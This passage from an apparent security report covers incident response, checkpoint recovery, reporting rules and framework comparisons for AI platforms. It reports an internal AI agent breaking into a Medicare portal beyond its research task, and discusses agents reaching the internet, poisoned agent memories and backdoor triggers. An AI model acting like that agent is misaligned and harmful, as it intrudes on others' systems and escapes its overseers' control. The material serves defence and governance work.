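The Hugging Face intruder averaged 2.7 actions a minute. At that pace, an agent could take about 400 actions in two and a half hours, but only one or two in 35 seconds. However, the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so the system would not have shortened the time people spent deciding in September. OpenAI has since automated that decision for one case, so the job now stops without waiting for a person if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

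If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, frontier research jobs get no model output until it works again. This prevents an agent from escaping control by attacking the system, but it also means one fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. A research team can tolerate an outage more easily than an insurer whose customers are waiting. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have a different architecture with their own shutdown procedures.

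Stopping a model's output may not stop everything the model has started. An agent may have launched an ordinary program on another machine, or created a credential that still works. The incident lead has to find and disable these separately.

Restarting paused jobs also needs a decision. After July, OpenAI examined its paused jobs one by one and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

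### Rollback and quarantine

When an intruder has used a stolen token, investigators have to assume that the intruder used every permission it carried until the logs show otherwise. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists what an attacker with an operator's access can do: steal data, make unsafe policy changes, abuse logs and prevent a rollback. An intruder could prevent a rollback by deleting the older versions, so access to backups must require credentials that an ordinary platform operator does not have.

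| What the intruder may have changed | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Live weights | Compare the hash with the approved baseline | Restore the approved version |
| Prompts and filters | Compare with the saved configuration | Restore them with the matching weights |
| Documents the assistant searches | List everything added or changed since the leak | Quarantine |
| An agent's memory | List new entries and trace their sources | Quarantine |
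| Training checkpoints | Find the earliest time tampering could have begun | Return to one saved before then |
| Shared software | Compare with signed originals | Reinstall |

A routine rollback restores the weights and configuration but not the documents or the agent's memory, which are stored outside the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly note that "poisoning" may refer to training data, searchable documents, tool descriptions, memories or monitoring logs. The operator has to find out which of these the intruder altered before choosing a remedy.

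Quarantine means moving suspect material to a place where investigators can read it but the assistant cannot. It is better than deletion at this stage because the material is evidence and most of it is probably genuine. If the token leaked six days ago and the insurer has added 4,000 documents since then, all 4,000 are suspect. Checking them at two minutes each would take one person about 133 hours. The insurer should decide which to check first, since it knows which customers have urgent claims.

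An agent's memories are harder to clean. An agent that reads a planted document on Monday might write itself a note to approve all repairs from a certain garage. Removing the document on Wednesday doesn't delete the note, and neither does restoring last week's weights. If each memory has a record of its source, the operator can find the notes that came from suspect documents. Without these records, the operator may have to quarantine everything the agent has written since the leak.

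If the intruder only copied the weights, there is nothing to roll back. But the intruder can now test attacks on a private copy, where the platform's monitoring cannot detect them, and then use the successful ones against the live assistant. The operator and the model provider should therefore retest the filters around the model and consider replacing the model earlier than planned.

Much of emergency response and recovery for large-model platforms has no settled procedure. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang identify incident response as an open problem for adaptive language-model systems, which change as they are used.

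### Safe mode

In clause 5.1.7 of TS 104 033, ETSI recommends a safe mode in which an attacked or disrupted platform runs only a minimal set of tasks. These should include at least a recovery procedure that returns the platform to a "predefined normal state".

An informative annex describes the minimal system, which is the part that would run in this mode. It is a small, protected body of code in the hardware layer, with everything needed for recovery in any condition short of physical destruction. The annex lists no messages between the minimal system and other modules. This is a sensible precaution, because a recovery system that relied on a compromised operating system could be compromised too. However, an example in clause 5.2.5, on training recovery, lists the minimal system among the modules that can "cooperate" to recover training, but doesn't explain how.

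ETSI doesn't define the normal state or say who keeps it up to date. If it dates from the day the machine left the factory, recovery will remove the intruder's changes along with every security patch installed since then. The intruder could then return through a flaw that those patches had fixed. The operator has to reinstall the patches before reconnecting the machine to the network.

The annex also gives AI applications an interface for starting recovery, which an application provider could use to restore a broken machine quickly. On a shared platform, however, one tenant's application should not be able to reset a machine that others are using, so the operator needs to restrict who may call the interface.

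Clause 5.1.7 includes a second kind of automatic response, for accelerators. If a chip's temperature or power looks abnormal, the platform should slow the chip down or move its work elsewhere. This is a suitable response to a failing fan, but during an attack, moving the work could spread a tampered job to a clean machine. The operator should therefore isolate any job under investigation before the platform can move it.

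### Backup and training recovery

Clause 5.1.4.2 requires a platform to be able to back up and recover its configuration and "other data that may be required for system recovery". It does not specify how often to make backups, where to keep them or whether to test them. A platform would appear to conform even if it stored its only backup on the same cluster, under the same administrator account, where an intruder with a stolen token for that account could delete both the backup and the original data.

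ETSI's requirements for training are stricter. Clause 5.2.5 requires any platform that trains models to have a recovery service for use after accidental errors and cyberattacks. The service must restore the training procedure, intermediate data, results and system parameters "to the time point of system abnormality", and resume training once the platform has recovered.

In practice, recovery depends on checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the weights at one moment and the other values needed to resume training, such as the position in the dataset. After a crash, the platform loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. It cannot return to the exact moment of the crash unless it saved a checkpoint just then, so the clause, read strictly, requires something that training systems do not normally provide.

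### Calculating the recovery point

The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent work, measured in time, that an operator accepts losing. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the worst crash comes just before the next save:

10,000 accelerators × 0.5 hours = 5,000 accelerator-hours

If a training run on 10,000 accelerators saves its state every 30 minutes, a crash can lose up to 5,000 accelerator-hours of work. Crashes at random moments would lose 2,500 on average. Saving every ten minutes would cut the maximum to about 1,667, but each save may interrupt training, so the operator has to balance the time spent saving against the work repeated after a crash.

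Let s be the time that training stops for each save, T the time between saves, and M the average time between crashes. The share of the cluster's time that goes to waste is roughly:

waste = s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the average loss per crash, T/2, divided by the time between crashes. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2sM).

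With a one-minute save and a crash every three hours, T is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The cluster then wastes about 10.5% of its time, compared with 11.7% if it saves every 30 minutes. The formula leaves out restart time, which adds the same amount per crash whatever the interval.

ETSI expects quick detection to shorten the recovery point objective, but the operator sets that objective in advance, and the checkpoint interval determines whether the platform can meet it after a crash. Quick detection matters far more when an attacker has altered the training without stopping it.

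### When the newest checkpoint is the wrong one

The calculation above assumes that the operator notices a crash immediately and that the last checkpoint is good. Suppose instead that an intruder alters the training data at 10:00 on Monday and the operator finds out at 10:00 on Wednesday. By then the platform has saved about 96 checkpoints, and each may contain the effects of the altered data. The newest is the worst one to restore because it has trained on that data the longest.

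The operator has to return to the last checkpoint before the tampering. That discards 48 hours of work on 10,000 accelerators, or 480,000 accelerator-hours, plus up to 5,000 more because the last clean checkpoint may predate the tampering by half an hour. The total is almost a hundred times the worst loss from a crash. ETSI's "time point of system abnormality" would be safe here only if it meant the moment the tampering began, since a service that went by the moment of detection would restore a checkpoint that already contains the damage.

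Many teams delete old checkpoints to save space. If this operator keeps only the latest 20, the oldest is ten hours old and no clean one survives. It could instead keep every checkpoint from the past day and one from each of the 29 days before, for a total of 77, compared with 1,440 if it kept them all for 30 days. The older checkpoints are further apart, so the operator may lose up to another day of work by returning to one, but it does not have to start again from the beginning.

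If investigators know a sign of the tampering that persists in later checkpoints, such as a phrase that triggers a backdoor, they can find the last clean checkpoint by testing the middle one and halving the range each time. Seven tests are enough for 96 checkpoints. If they know of no such sign, a checkpoint that passes its tests may still be compromised, so they have to use the logs to establish when the intruder first had access and choose a checkpoint from before that.

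The release manager should approve the choice of checkpoint, because the training team has a strong reason to prefer the newest one. The cause also has to be removed before training resumes. If the ByteDance colleagues' account is right, the sabotage was in a shared copy of PyTorch, so training with that copy would have gone wrong again from any checkpoint.

### Reporting deadlines

The law may require a report long before recovery is complete. The four sets of rules below differ in who has to report, which incidents count and who receives the report.

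| Rules | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025 | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 hours for central government bodies, 4 hours for other network operators | Within 30 days of the end of the response | Depends on the operator; the provincial cyberspace authority for most companies |
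| NIS2, the EU directive on network security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 | Final report a month after the notification | National authority or incident response team |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None fixed | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |

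The Chinese deadlines apply to incidents that the measures rank as "relatively major" or worse, for example because of the amount of personal data leaked or money lost. An operator has to judge the rank within the same few hours. In the example, if the operator recognised a reportable incident at 02:10, its report would be due by 06:10, when it might not yet know whether the intruder had accessed customers' claims.

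NIS2 covers cloud and data-centre providers, among others, and applies to significant incidents. The European Commission's implementing rules for these providers count the theft of a provider's own trade secrets as significant. An operator whose own model was stolen would therefore probably have to send a warning by 02:10 on Wednesday. If the stolen model belonged to a tenant, the operator would have to check the other criteria, such as the effect on its service.

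The code of practice is voluntary, but it sets out how developers can meet a reporting duty in the EU AI Act. Under the code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including theft of a model's weights, and two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, the shortest deadline. The code's safety commitments cover only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and the insurer's assistant is probably too small to qualify.

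SB 53 also covers only frontier developers, and it defines a reportable incident more narrowly. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that hurt nobody would not have to be reported on that ground.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the European and Californian rules to its models. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, "in some cases", the risk that models it uses internally could get around oversight.

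### The Medicare portal breach

The breach of an Australian government portal in June 2026 is a good test of these rules because an AI agent carried it out and the agent's developer was the first to find out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

An internal OpenAI agent without a public model's usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the prime minister gave the date as 18 June, presumably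 because of the time difference.

According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the model found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public interface without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

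| Event | Date (Australian time) | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 02:42 | 29 days or more |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September, 14:12 | 35.5 hours |
| Agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

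OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then emailed a warning to the agency's public tip inbox, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The agency's inbox and the government's internal channels also added delays.

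China's measures would not have applied, because they cover networks and network services in China. NIS2 would not have applied either. The portal belonged to an Australian agency, and the breach did not disrupt any service that OpenAI provides in the EU.

It is less clear whether the EU code required a report. OpenAI has signed the code, and the agent broke into someone else's system. But the agent was internal, and OpenAI could argue that its model was not on the EU market or that reading some program files was not a serious breach. If the five-day deadline applied, it would have run from when OpenAI knew its model was involved, so a report would have been due by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia.

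SB 53 covers OpenAI as a developer but probably doesn't cover the Medicare breach, since nobody is known to have been hurt. The law also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the published account of the breach describes no such deception. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report the breach.

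A report filed on time would still have gone to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento. None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to warn a foreign organisation whose server its agent has entered, although that organisation is the one that can fix the flaw. The rules would not have shortened the first 54 days either, because their deadlines depend on someone noticing the incident. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

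### Review and disclosure

A review after the incident should measure each delay separately, because the remedies differ. The operator needs better monitoring if the alarm was late, but if the alarm was prompt and the decision was slow, as on 20 September, it needs a default action or someone with clearer authority. A manager from outside the response team should lead the review, since responders may otherwise be judging their own decisions.

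Someone also has to decide whether to make the incident public. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. This helps prevent a single manager from suppressing a report. But the group is part of OpenAI, so where no law applies, the company still decides what to disclose about its own failures.

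The most useful follow-up to the leaked token is to repeat the incident as an exercise. The operator gives a tester a harmless 140 GB file and a token with the same permissions as the leaked one, then measures how much of it leaves the platform before the transfer stops. The operator should also restore the assistant from backup on a separate machine, using only the people and credentials that would be available at two in the morning.

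## How platform standards compare with other security frameworks

An operator hoping to host an insurer's claims assistant might offer an ISO certificate, a completed questionnaire on AI controls, and a supplier's declaration that the platform conforms to ETSI's TS 104 033. The certificate covers how the operator manages risk, the questionnaire covers the controls it has chosen, and the declaration covers what the platform can do. The insurer still wouldn't know how capable a thief the platform could keep out, because few frameworks cover this.

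### Management systems

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known standard for managing information security. Under the 2022 edition, an organisation assesses its risks, decides how to treat each one, and compares its decisions with a list of 93 controls. It can leave out a control if it records the reason in its statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, applies a similar method to AI. It also covers matters beyond security, such as the effects of an AI system on the people it makes decisions about.

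The organisation also chooses which sites and services its management system covers. An operator could hold a valid certificate for its offices and customer support while its training cluster is outside its scope. The insurer should therefore ask for the certificate, the scope and the statement of applicability.

TS 104 033 refers to neither standard. In April 2025, ETSI's baseline for AI systems listed ISO/IEC 27001 among the documents necessary for applying it. The December edition, EN 304 223, lists ISO/IEC 27001 only as background.

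### Control catalogues

SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue, has more than 1,000 controls in 20 families. Federal agencies have to use it, and other organisations may. Because the controls apply to any information system, NIST is writing overlays for AI, one use case at a time. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adds guidance on applying them. Organisations can adopt as many of the suggestions as they like.

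NIST had hoped to publish the first draft of its AI control overlays early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. But *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), issued in January, is only an annotated outline. Its first overlay is for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts demand, and does not cover assistants that generate text. NIST's project page showed nothing newer in August 2026. The page also calls the project overlays for "SI Systems", because US agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence. A mapping between SP 800-53 and NIST's guidance for AI developers would help those developers, but NIST (2025) described that work as "resources pending".

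NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft, and NIST scheduled a workshop on it for January 2026. The profile follows the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general list of results that a security programme should achieve, and includes ways to use AI for defence. Because it describes results without specifying how to achieve them, it can help an operator find gaps but gives an auditor less to test than a control would.

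China's classified protection scheme is stricter, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow it. An operator assigns each system a level from one to five, according to the harm its failure would cause, and registers systems at level two or above with the police. GB/T 22239-2019 contains the baseline requirements for levels one to four. A level-one system should withstand attacks by an individual with few resources, while a level-four system should withstand attacks by a hostile state-level organisation. The standard adds requirements for cloud computing, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems, but not for AI.

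The AI Controls Matrix is the only finished AI-specific catalogue among these. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports 247 controls in 18 domains. Seventeen come from the Cloud Security Alliance's older cloud matrix. The one new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls, about 5% of the total.

The matrix also divides duties among model providers, application providers, cloud providers, platform operators and AI customers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the model provider is responsible for hardening a model against adversarial inputs, because this requires access to the weights. Those who use an openly published model are responsible for assessing its risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes the insurer accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it builds. ETSI wrote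 TS 104 033 for platform designers and did not divide duties this way.

### AI baselines

ETSI's EN 304 223 has 72 provisions under 13 principles. It assigns duties to organisations, whereas TS 104 033 sets requirements for the machines and software they use. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the EN 304 223 baseline to guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and a British government code of practice. EN 304 223 is a European standard, but its Estonian catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation behind it.

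Singapore Standards' *Cybersecurity practices for large language model applications* (TR 147:2026) covers systems built on large language models, including their datasets, open-source tools and infrastructure. Organisations can adapt its recommendations to their size and risk tolerance. It covers ethics, transparency and explainability only where they affect security. TS 104 033, by contrast, requires a platform to support a separate ETSI specification on transparency and explicability.

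### Security levels for frontier developers

In 2024 RAND published a report on protecting the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: standard operations by leading state cyber agencies.
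- Level 5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND's level 3 is meant to withstand roughly ten specialist attackers with up to $1 million, and level 5 about a thousand with up to $1 billion. RAND warned that if AI advanced rapidly, developers would have to invest far more in security than they were on course to.

Developers have since used RAND's security levels in their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security roughly equal to level 4 for a model that could automate the work of the company's AI research teams. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state operations. These frameworks are easier to change than an external standard because the developer writes the rules and decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

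The security chapter of the EU code of practice slightly limits developers' freedom to choose which attackers they intend to stop. Developers that sign the code must include insiders and outside attackers other than states, which is close to RAND's level 3. They must also protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The chapter exempts a model if the weights of a more capable one are already public.

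RAND's later guidance for organisations in general uses lists of controls instead of attacker levels. RAND ranked the controls by adding up the threats each one addresses, weighted by importance. The ranking is a reasonable order in which to start work, but it is based on calculated potential benefits rather than measurements of how many attacks the controls stop.

### The frameworks side by side

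| Framework | What is secured | Attacker assumed | Binding force | Lifecycle stages covered | How conformity is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 033 | AI computing platform and the assets on it | List of threats, no level of skill | Voluntary, or by contract | Platform design, training and serving; not retirement | Supplier's declaration; no test method |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | An organisation's information; its use of AI | Organisation's own risk assessment | Voluntary, often by contract | 27001 has no model stages; 42001 covers the AI lifecycle | Certification audit |
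| NIST SP 800-53 and AI overlays | Any information system | Depends on impact level and risk | Catalogue binds US agencies; overlays voluntary | System lifecycle; overlays by use case | Assessment of selected controls |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | AI systems, and AI used in defence | Organisation's own risk assessment | Voluntary draft | Arranged by security results, not stages | Self-assessment |
| GB/T 22239-2019 | Networks and information systems | From an individual to a state-level organisation | Required in practice by Chinese law | Building and running a system | Licensed assessors |
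| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | AI and cloud services | List of threats | Voluntary, or by contract | Preparation to retirement | Self-assessment or outside audit |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Organisation's own threat analysis | Voluntary, or by contract | Design to end of life | Separate specification |
| TR 147:2026 | Systems built on language models | Organisation's own tolerance of risk | Recommendations only | Development to maintenance | No certification scheme in its scope |
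| RAND's five levels | Weights of frontier models | Five levels, from amateurs to states | None | As long as the weights need protection | No certification |
| EU code, security chapter | Models with systemic risk | At least non-state outsiders and insiders | Voluntary, but supports legal duties | Until the weights are public or deleted | Outside reviews; EU AI Office |
| Developers' own frameworks | Their most capable models | Chosen by the developer | Mostly self-imposed | Mostly after a capability threshold | Mainly the developer's own reports |

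The frameworks differ most in their assumptions about the attacker. ETSI's TS 104 033 lists types of attack without specifying the attacker's skill or budget, so a platform could meet every mandatory rule and still withstand only a casual intruder. The Chinese scheme and RAND both grade attackers, but an operator cannot simply convert one scale into the other, because the Chinese level depends on the harm a failure would cause, while a developer using RAND's scale chooses which attackers to keep out.

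### How conformity is checked

For ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001, an accredited body audits the organisation and usually issues a three-year certificate, with a smaller audit every year. In China, licensed assessors test level-three systems annually. The alliance's STAR for AI scheme has a self-assessment of up to 320 questions at Level 1 and an outside audit at Level 2, as Bregkou explains. A customer therefore has to ask for the level, since a STAR listing may mean only that the operator filled in the questionnaire.

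An audit is more useful when the assessor has specific things to test. For the keys that protect model weights, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has auditors confirm that no key is written into code or model containers, that each key has only one purpose, and that logs show who used it. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants assessors to be independent of the teams that build and run the system.

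The Cloud Security Alliance is preparing an annex on catastrophic risk. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), it planned to develop validation protocols by December 2026 and start pilot assessments in 2027. The first public registry entries are due in the second half of 2027.

ETSI's arrangements for assessing conformance are less mature. A separate specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformance with EN 304 223, but according to techUK it was still in development in January 2026. TS 104 033 has no test procedure of its own, so two assessors could reasonably disagree, for example, about what counts as protecting logs from unauthorised access.

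Yearly audits also go out of date quickly on a platform that changes often. An operator that releases a new model version every two weeks makes about 26 releases between audits. To address this, ETSI published TS 104 008, a framework for continuously auditing AI systems that change over time (CADE, *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*, 2026). Continuous auditing can quickly find a missing signature or an expired key, but it is less suited to judging whether a release manager reads what they approve.

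### Limiting access to model weights

The table shows what each framework requires of the organisation holding the 140 GB of weights behind the claims assistant if a researcher wants to copy them.

| Framework | Rule on access | Does it name models or weights? | Who decides how strict it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 104 033 | Least privilege for the platform; confidentiality of stored models | Models | Designer and operator |
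| ISO/IEC 27001 | Access follows the organisation's own policy | No | The organisation |
| SP 800-53 | Only the access that a task requires | No | The organisation, within its baseline |
| GB/T 22239, level three | Rules for each user or process and each file | No | Operator, above a fixed minimum |
| AI Controls Matrix | Separate access to training data and to trained weights | Weights | Provider, with possible outside audit |
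| EN 304 223 | "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights | Weights | Developer |
| TR 147:2026 | Recommendations covering model files | Models | The organisation |
| EU code | Only necessary people and software, with encryption and a register of copies | Weights | Developer, within the code's goal |

If a researcher asks to copy a model's weights, ISO/IEC 27001 allows it as long as the request follows the operator's access policy, even if that policy is lax. NIST SP 800-53 is stricter because the researcher's task must require the copy. China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme does not mention weights, but its level-three rules apply to individual files, so the operator can give the researcher access to one model without giving access to all of them.

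The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix goes further by separating duties around the weights. Under its guidance, a researcher with access to the training data should not also have access to the finished weights. This is sensible because someone with both could take everything needed to continue the work elsewhere. Developers get access only to the parts of the model they are working on, and their privileges expire.

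EN 304 223 uses "shall" to require developers to protect model weights, but the protection need only be "proportionate", so developers decide how much is enough. The requirement does not apply to operators that store the weights for them. It can therefore be easier to meet than the equivalent requirement in the general catalogue, even though EN 304 223 is newer and more specific.

Guidance for frontier developers is the most concrete. RAND's 2024 report advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Its later control list calls for encrypting the weights and restricting access by role and privilege. Under the EU code, signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory. The code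 accepts other measures if they achieve the same result.

Some developers also limit how fast data can leave, which helps even when an intruder has valid credentials. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included limits on outbound traffic and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. If the assistant's machines normally send 2 GB of answers a day, the operator could cap their outbound traffic at 5 GB a day. Copying 140 GB of weights would then take 28 days, or seven if the thief compressed each weight from 16 bits to 4. The limit only delays the theft, so the operator must notice the traffic and respond within that time.

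### Mandatory access rules and recommended detection

Clause 5.1 of TS 104 033 contains the requirements for the platform itself. The table counts every "shall" and "should" in it.

| Clause | Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2 | Identity and access | 5 | 0 |
| 5.1.3 | Integrity | 1 | 1 |
| 5.1.4 | Data protection | 3 | 0 |
| 5.1.5 | Audit logs | 3 | 1 |
| 5.1.6 | Detection and response | 0 | 4 |
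| 5.1.7 | Resilience | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 12 | 12 |

The totals are equal, but all 12 uses of "shall" are in the clauses on access, integrity, data and logs, with none in those on detection, response and resilience. The count is only a rough measure of strictness, because one rule can contain "shall" several times, and one "shall" in clause 5.1.5 is in brackets.

In Clause 4, the overview, ETSI states that the platform "shall support" six general services, including secure response and resilience. A strict assessor could therefore fail a platform that has no detection at all, but would have no minimum to apply because every measure in the detailed clauses is a recommendation.

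Two platforms could both claim to conform to a standard even if only one monitors for intruders. Suppose each faces 500 serious break-in attempts a year and its access controls stop 99% of them, so five intruders get in. A monitor that caught 80% of intruders would miss one of the five, on average. Without a monitor, the operator might not learn of any of them until a customer complained or the model weights appeared for sale.

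ETSI may have had practical reasons for this. An assessor can easily check whether a debugging port is disabled, but "anomaly" is hard to define in a way that suits every platform. The requirements also apply to both data centres and edge sites unless ETSI specifies otherwise, and a small edge machine may not have the capacity to run intrusion detection. ETSI could have solved the second problem by making detection mandatory only in data centres.

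Other frameworks set different priorities from TS 104 033. The least demanding of NIST's three main baselines, for low-impact systems, includes system monitoring and incident handling, but only the two higher baselines include least privilege. The Chinese scheme requires operators at level three to detect attacks at key points of the network and to prevent or limit them. A customer that relies on TS 104 033 should therefore require detection in its contract, with a maximum time for raising an alarm and a test that shows the operator can meet it.

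### The annexes that map to other standards

ETSI labels two annexes of TS 104 033 normative, meaning they form part of the requirements. Annex A applies the consumer-device standard EN 303 645 to AI platforms. It lists 78 provisions, 36 mandatory and 42 recommended. Only 11 of the mandatory provisions apply unconditionally.

ETSI says Annex A identifies the consumer provisions that cannot apply directly to a platform, but the annex identifies none. To fill in the form's blank columns, a supplier needs to know which provisions are relevant to a data centre.

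A summary table in clause 4 is supposed to match the consumer standard to ETSI's own clauses, but 11 of its 14 rows are blank. Notes elsewhere in the specification cite the consumer standard's sections on attack surfaces, software integrity and deletion of user data, so ETSI could have filled in at least three of the blank rows.

The completed rows also have problems. The row on storing keys and other sensitive security settings cites clause 5.1.4.2, which requires backup and recovery but does not mention secure storage. The row on default passwords is marked "n/a", yet Annex A lists five mandatory provisions under the same heading, subject to conditions such as whether the device uses passwords.

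The specification leaves unclear whether a platform has to meet the consumer standard. Under Clause 4, the standard's baseline requirements "apply", and Annex A is normative. But ETSI lists the standard among its informative references, which it describes as "not required for conformance". If a supplier ignored the annex and a customer insisted on it, both could cite the specification in support.

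Annex F maps the platform to EN 304 223 and covers 19 of that standard's 72 provisions. ETSI explains that only some of the provisions can be mapped, which is reasonable, since a platform cannot train staff. However, several of the omissions concern things a platform could help with:

- Protecting confidential weights.
- Limiting how often customers can query a model through its interface.
- Testing and maintaining plans for incidents and recovery.
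- Delivering security patches.
- Logging changes to system prompts.

The annex's omission of the provision on protecting weights is the hardest to explain. ETSI assigns that duty to developers and treats the platform as a "system operator", but the annex includes other provisions that apply only to developers, such as the one on separate environments for development and tuning.

The annex lists no matching clause for the five provisions on deployment, which mostly concern informing and supporting users. A note states that all of the specification's provisions apply to deployed systems, but none of them covers how an operator should inform users about the use of their data.

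Annex F also turns obligations into recommendations. EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. For this requirement, the annex states that the platform "should comply" with four clauses, of which only the one on training recovery contains mandatory rules. An operator could buy a conforming platform and still need to add its own detection to meet the baseline.

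### Is a separate platform standard necessary?

General security catalogues cover passwords, networks, backups and staff well but are weaker on accelerators. A typical control requires the operator to isolate one customer's processes from another's, but does not mention the accelerator's firmware, its memory, or its connection to the main processor. Platform buyers cannot add protections for these parts later by writing a better policy, because the protections depend on the chip and the software that comes with it.

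Model weights need unusual protection because the platform has to decrypt them to answer a question. Ordinary access controls do little against inference attacks, since the attacker may have a valid account and permission for every request.

The case for general controls is that many failures on AI platforms are ordinary security mistakes. DeepSeek left a database open without a password, and the Hugging Face intrusion involved a shared credential with full administrator rights. Any competent catalogue of security controls covers both. Of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix, 234 are outside the Model Security domain. Some of these also concern AI, such as the one on prompt injection, but most apply to any cloud service.

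Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links an earlier edition of the matrix to 144 controls in 19 of SP 800-53's 20 families, which suggests that an organisation already using SP 800-53 would not have to start again. But linked controls do not necessarily serve the same purpose. The map pairs SP 800-53's control on access enforcement with MDS-07, which in the current matrix covers hardening a model against adversarial inputs. Restricting who can use a model does not make its answers more reliable when an authorised user sends a manipulated image.

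The alliance's own comparison shows a similar overlap. Bregkou reports how far other frameworks cover the matrix's 247 controls:

| Framework | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These figures measure how much the frameworks' subjects overlap, not whether they provide equal protection. ISO/IEC 42001 scores well partly because its objectives are broad, while the matrix explains how to carry them out. NIST's risk framework scores poorly because NIST deliberately left infrastructure security to documents such as SP 800-53. The alliance also has an interest in the result, since each gap is a reason to use its matrix.

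Overlays are probably the better choice for duties people carry out, such as reviewing access and responding to incidents. An operator that already runs these processes only needs to know what changes for AI, and a separate standard would mean a second audit of much the same work. A platform standard is more useful for features suppliers have to build in, such as isolated accelerators and hardware that proves which software is running. An operator that prefers overlays has to write its own for large language models because NIST has not finished one yet.

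### Lifecycle stages with different threats

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) found that existing lifecycle frameworks often treat two different risks as one, even when they cover the whole lifecycle. Their stages follow the order of engineering work, so they group activities that face different attackers.

Many security frameworks group together supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample instructions and answers, and alignment, in which it learns from people's preferences between possible answers. Someone who prepares the samples can plant harmful instructions in them, and people can corrupt alignment by falsifying the preferences. Checking the samples would not reveal false preferences, so a standard that requires only "secure training" may miss one of the attacks.

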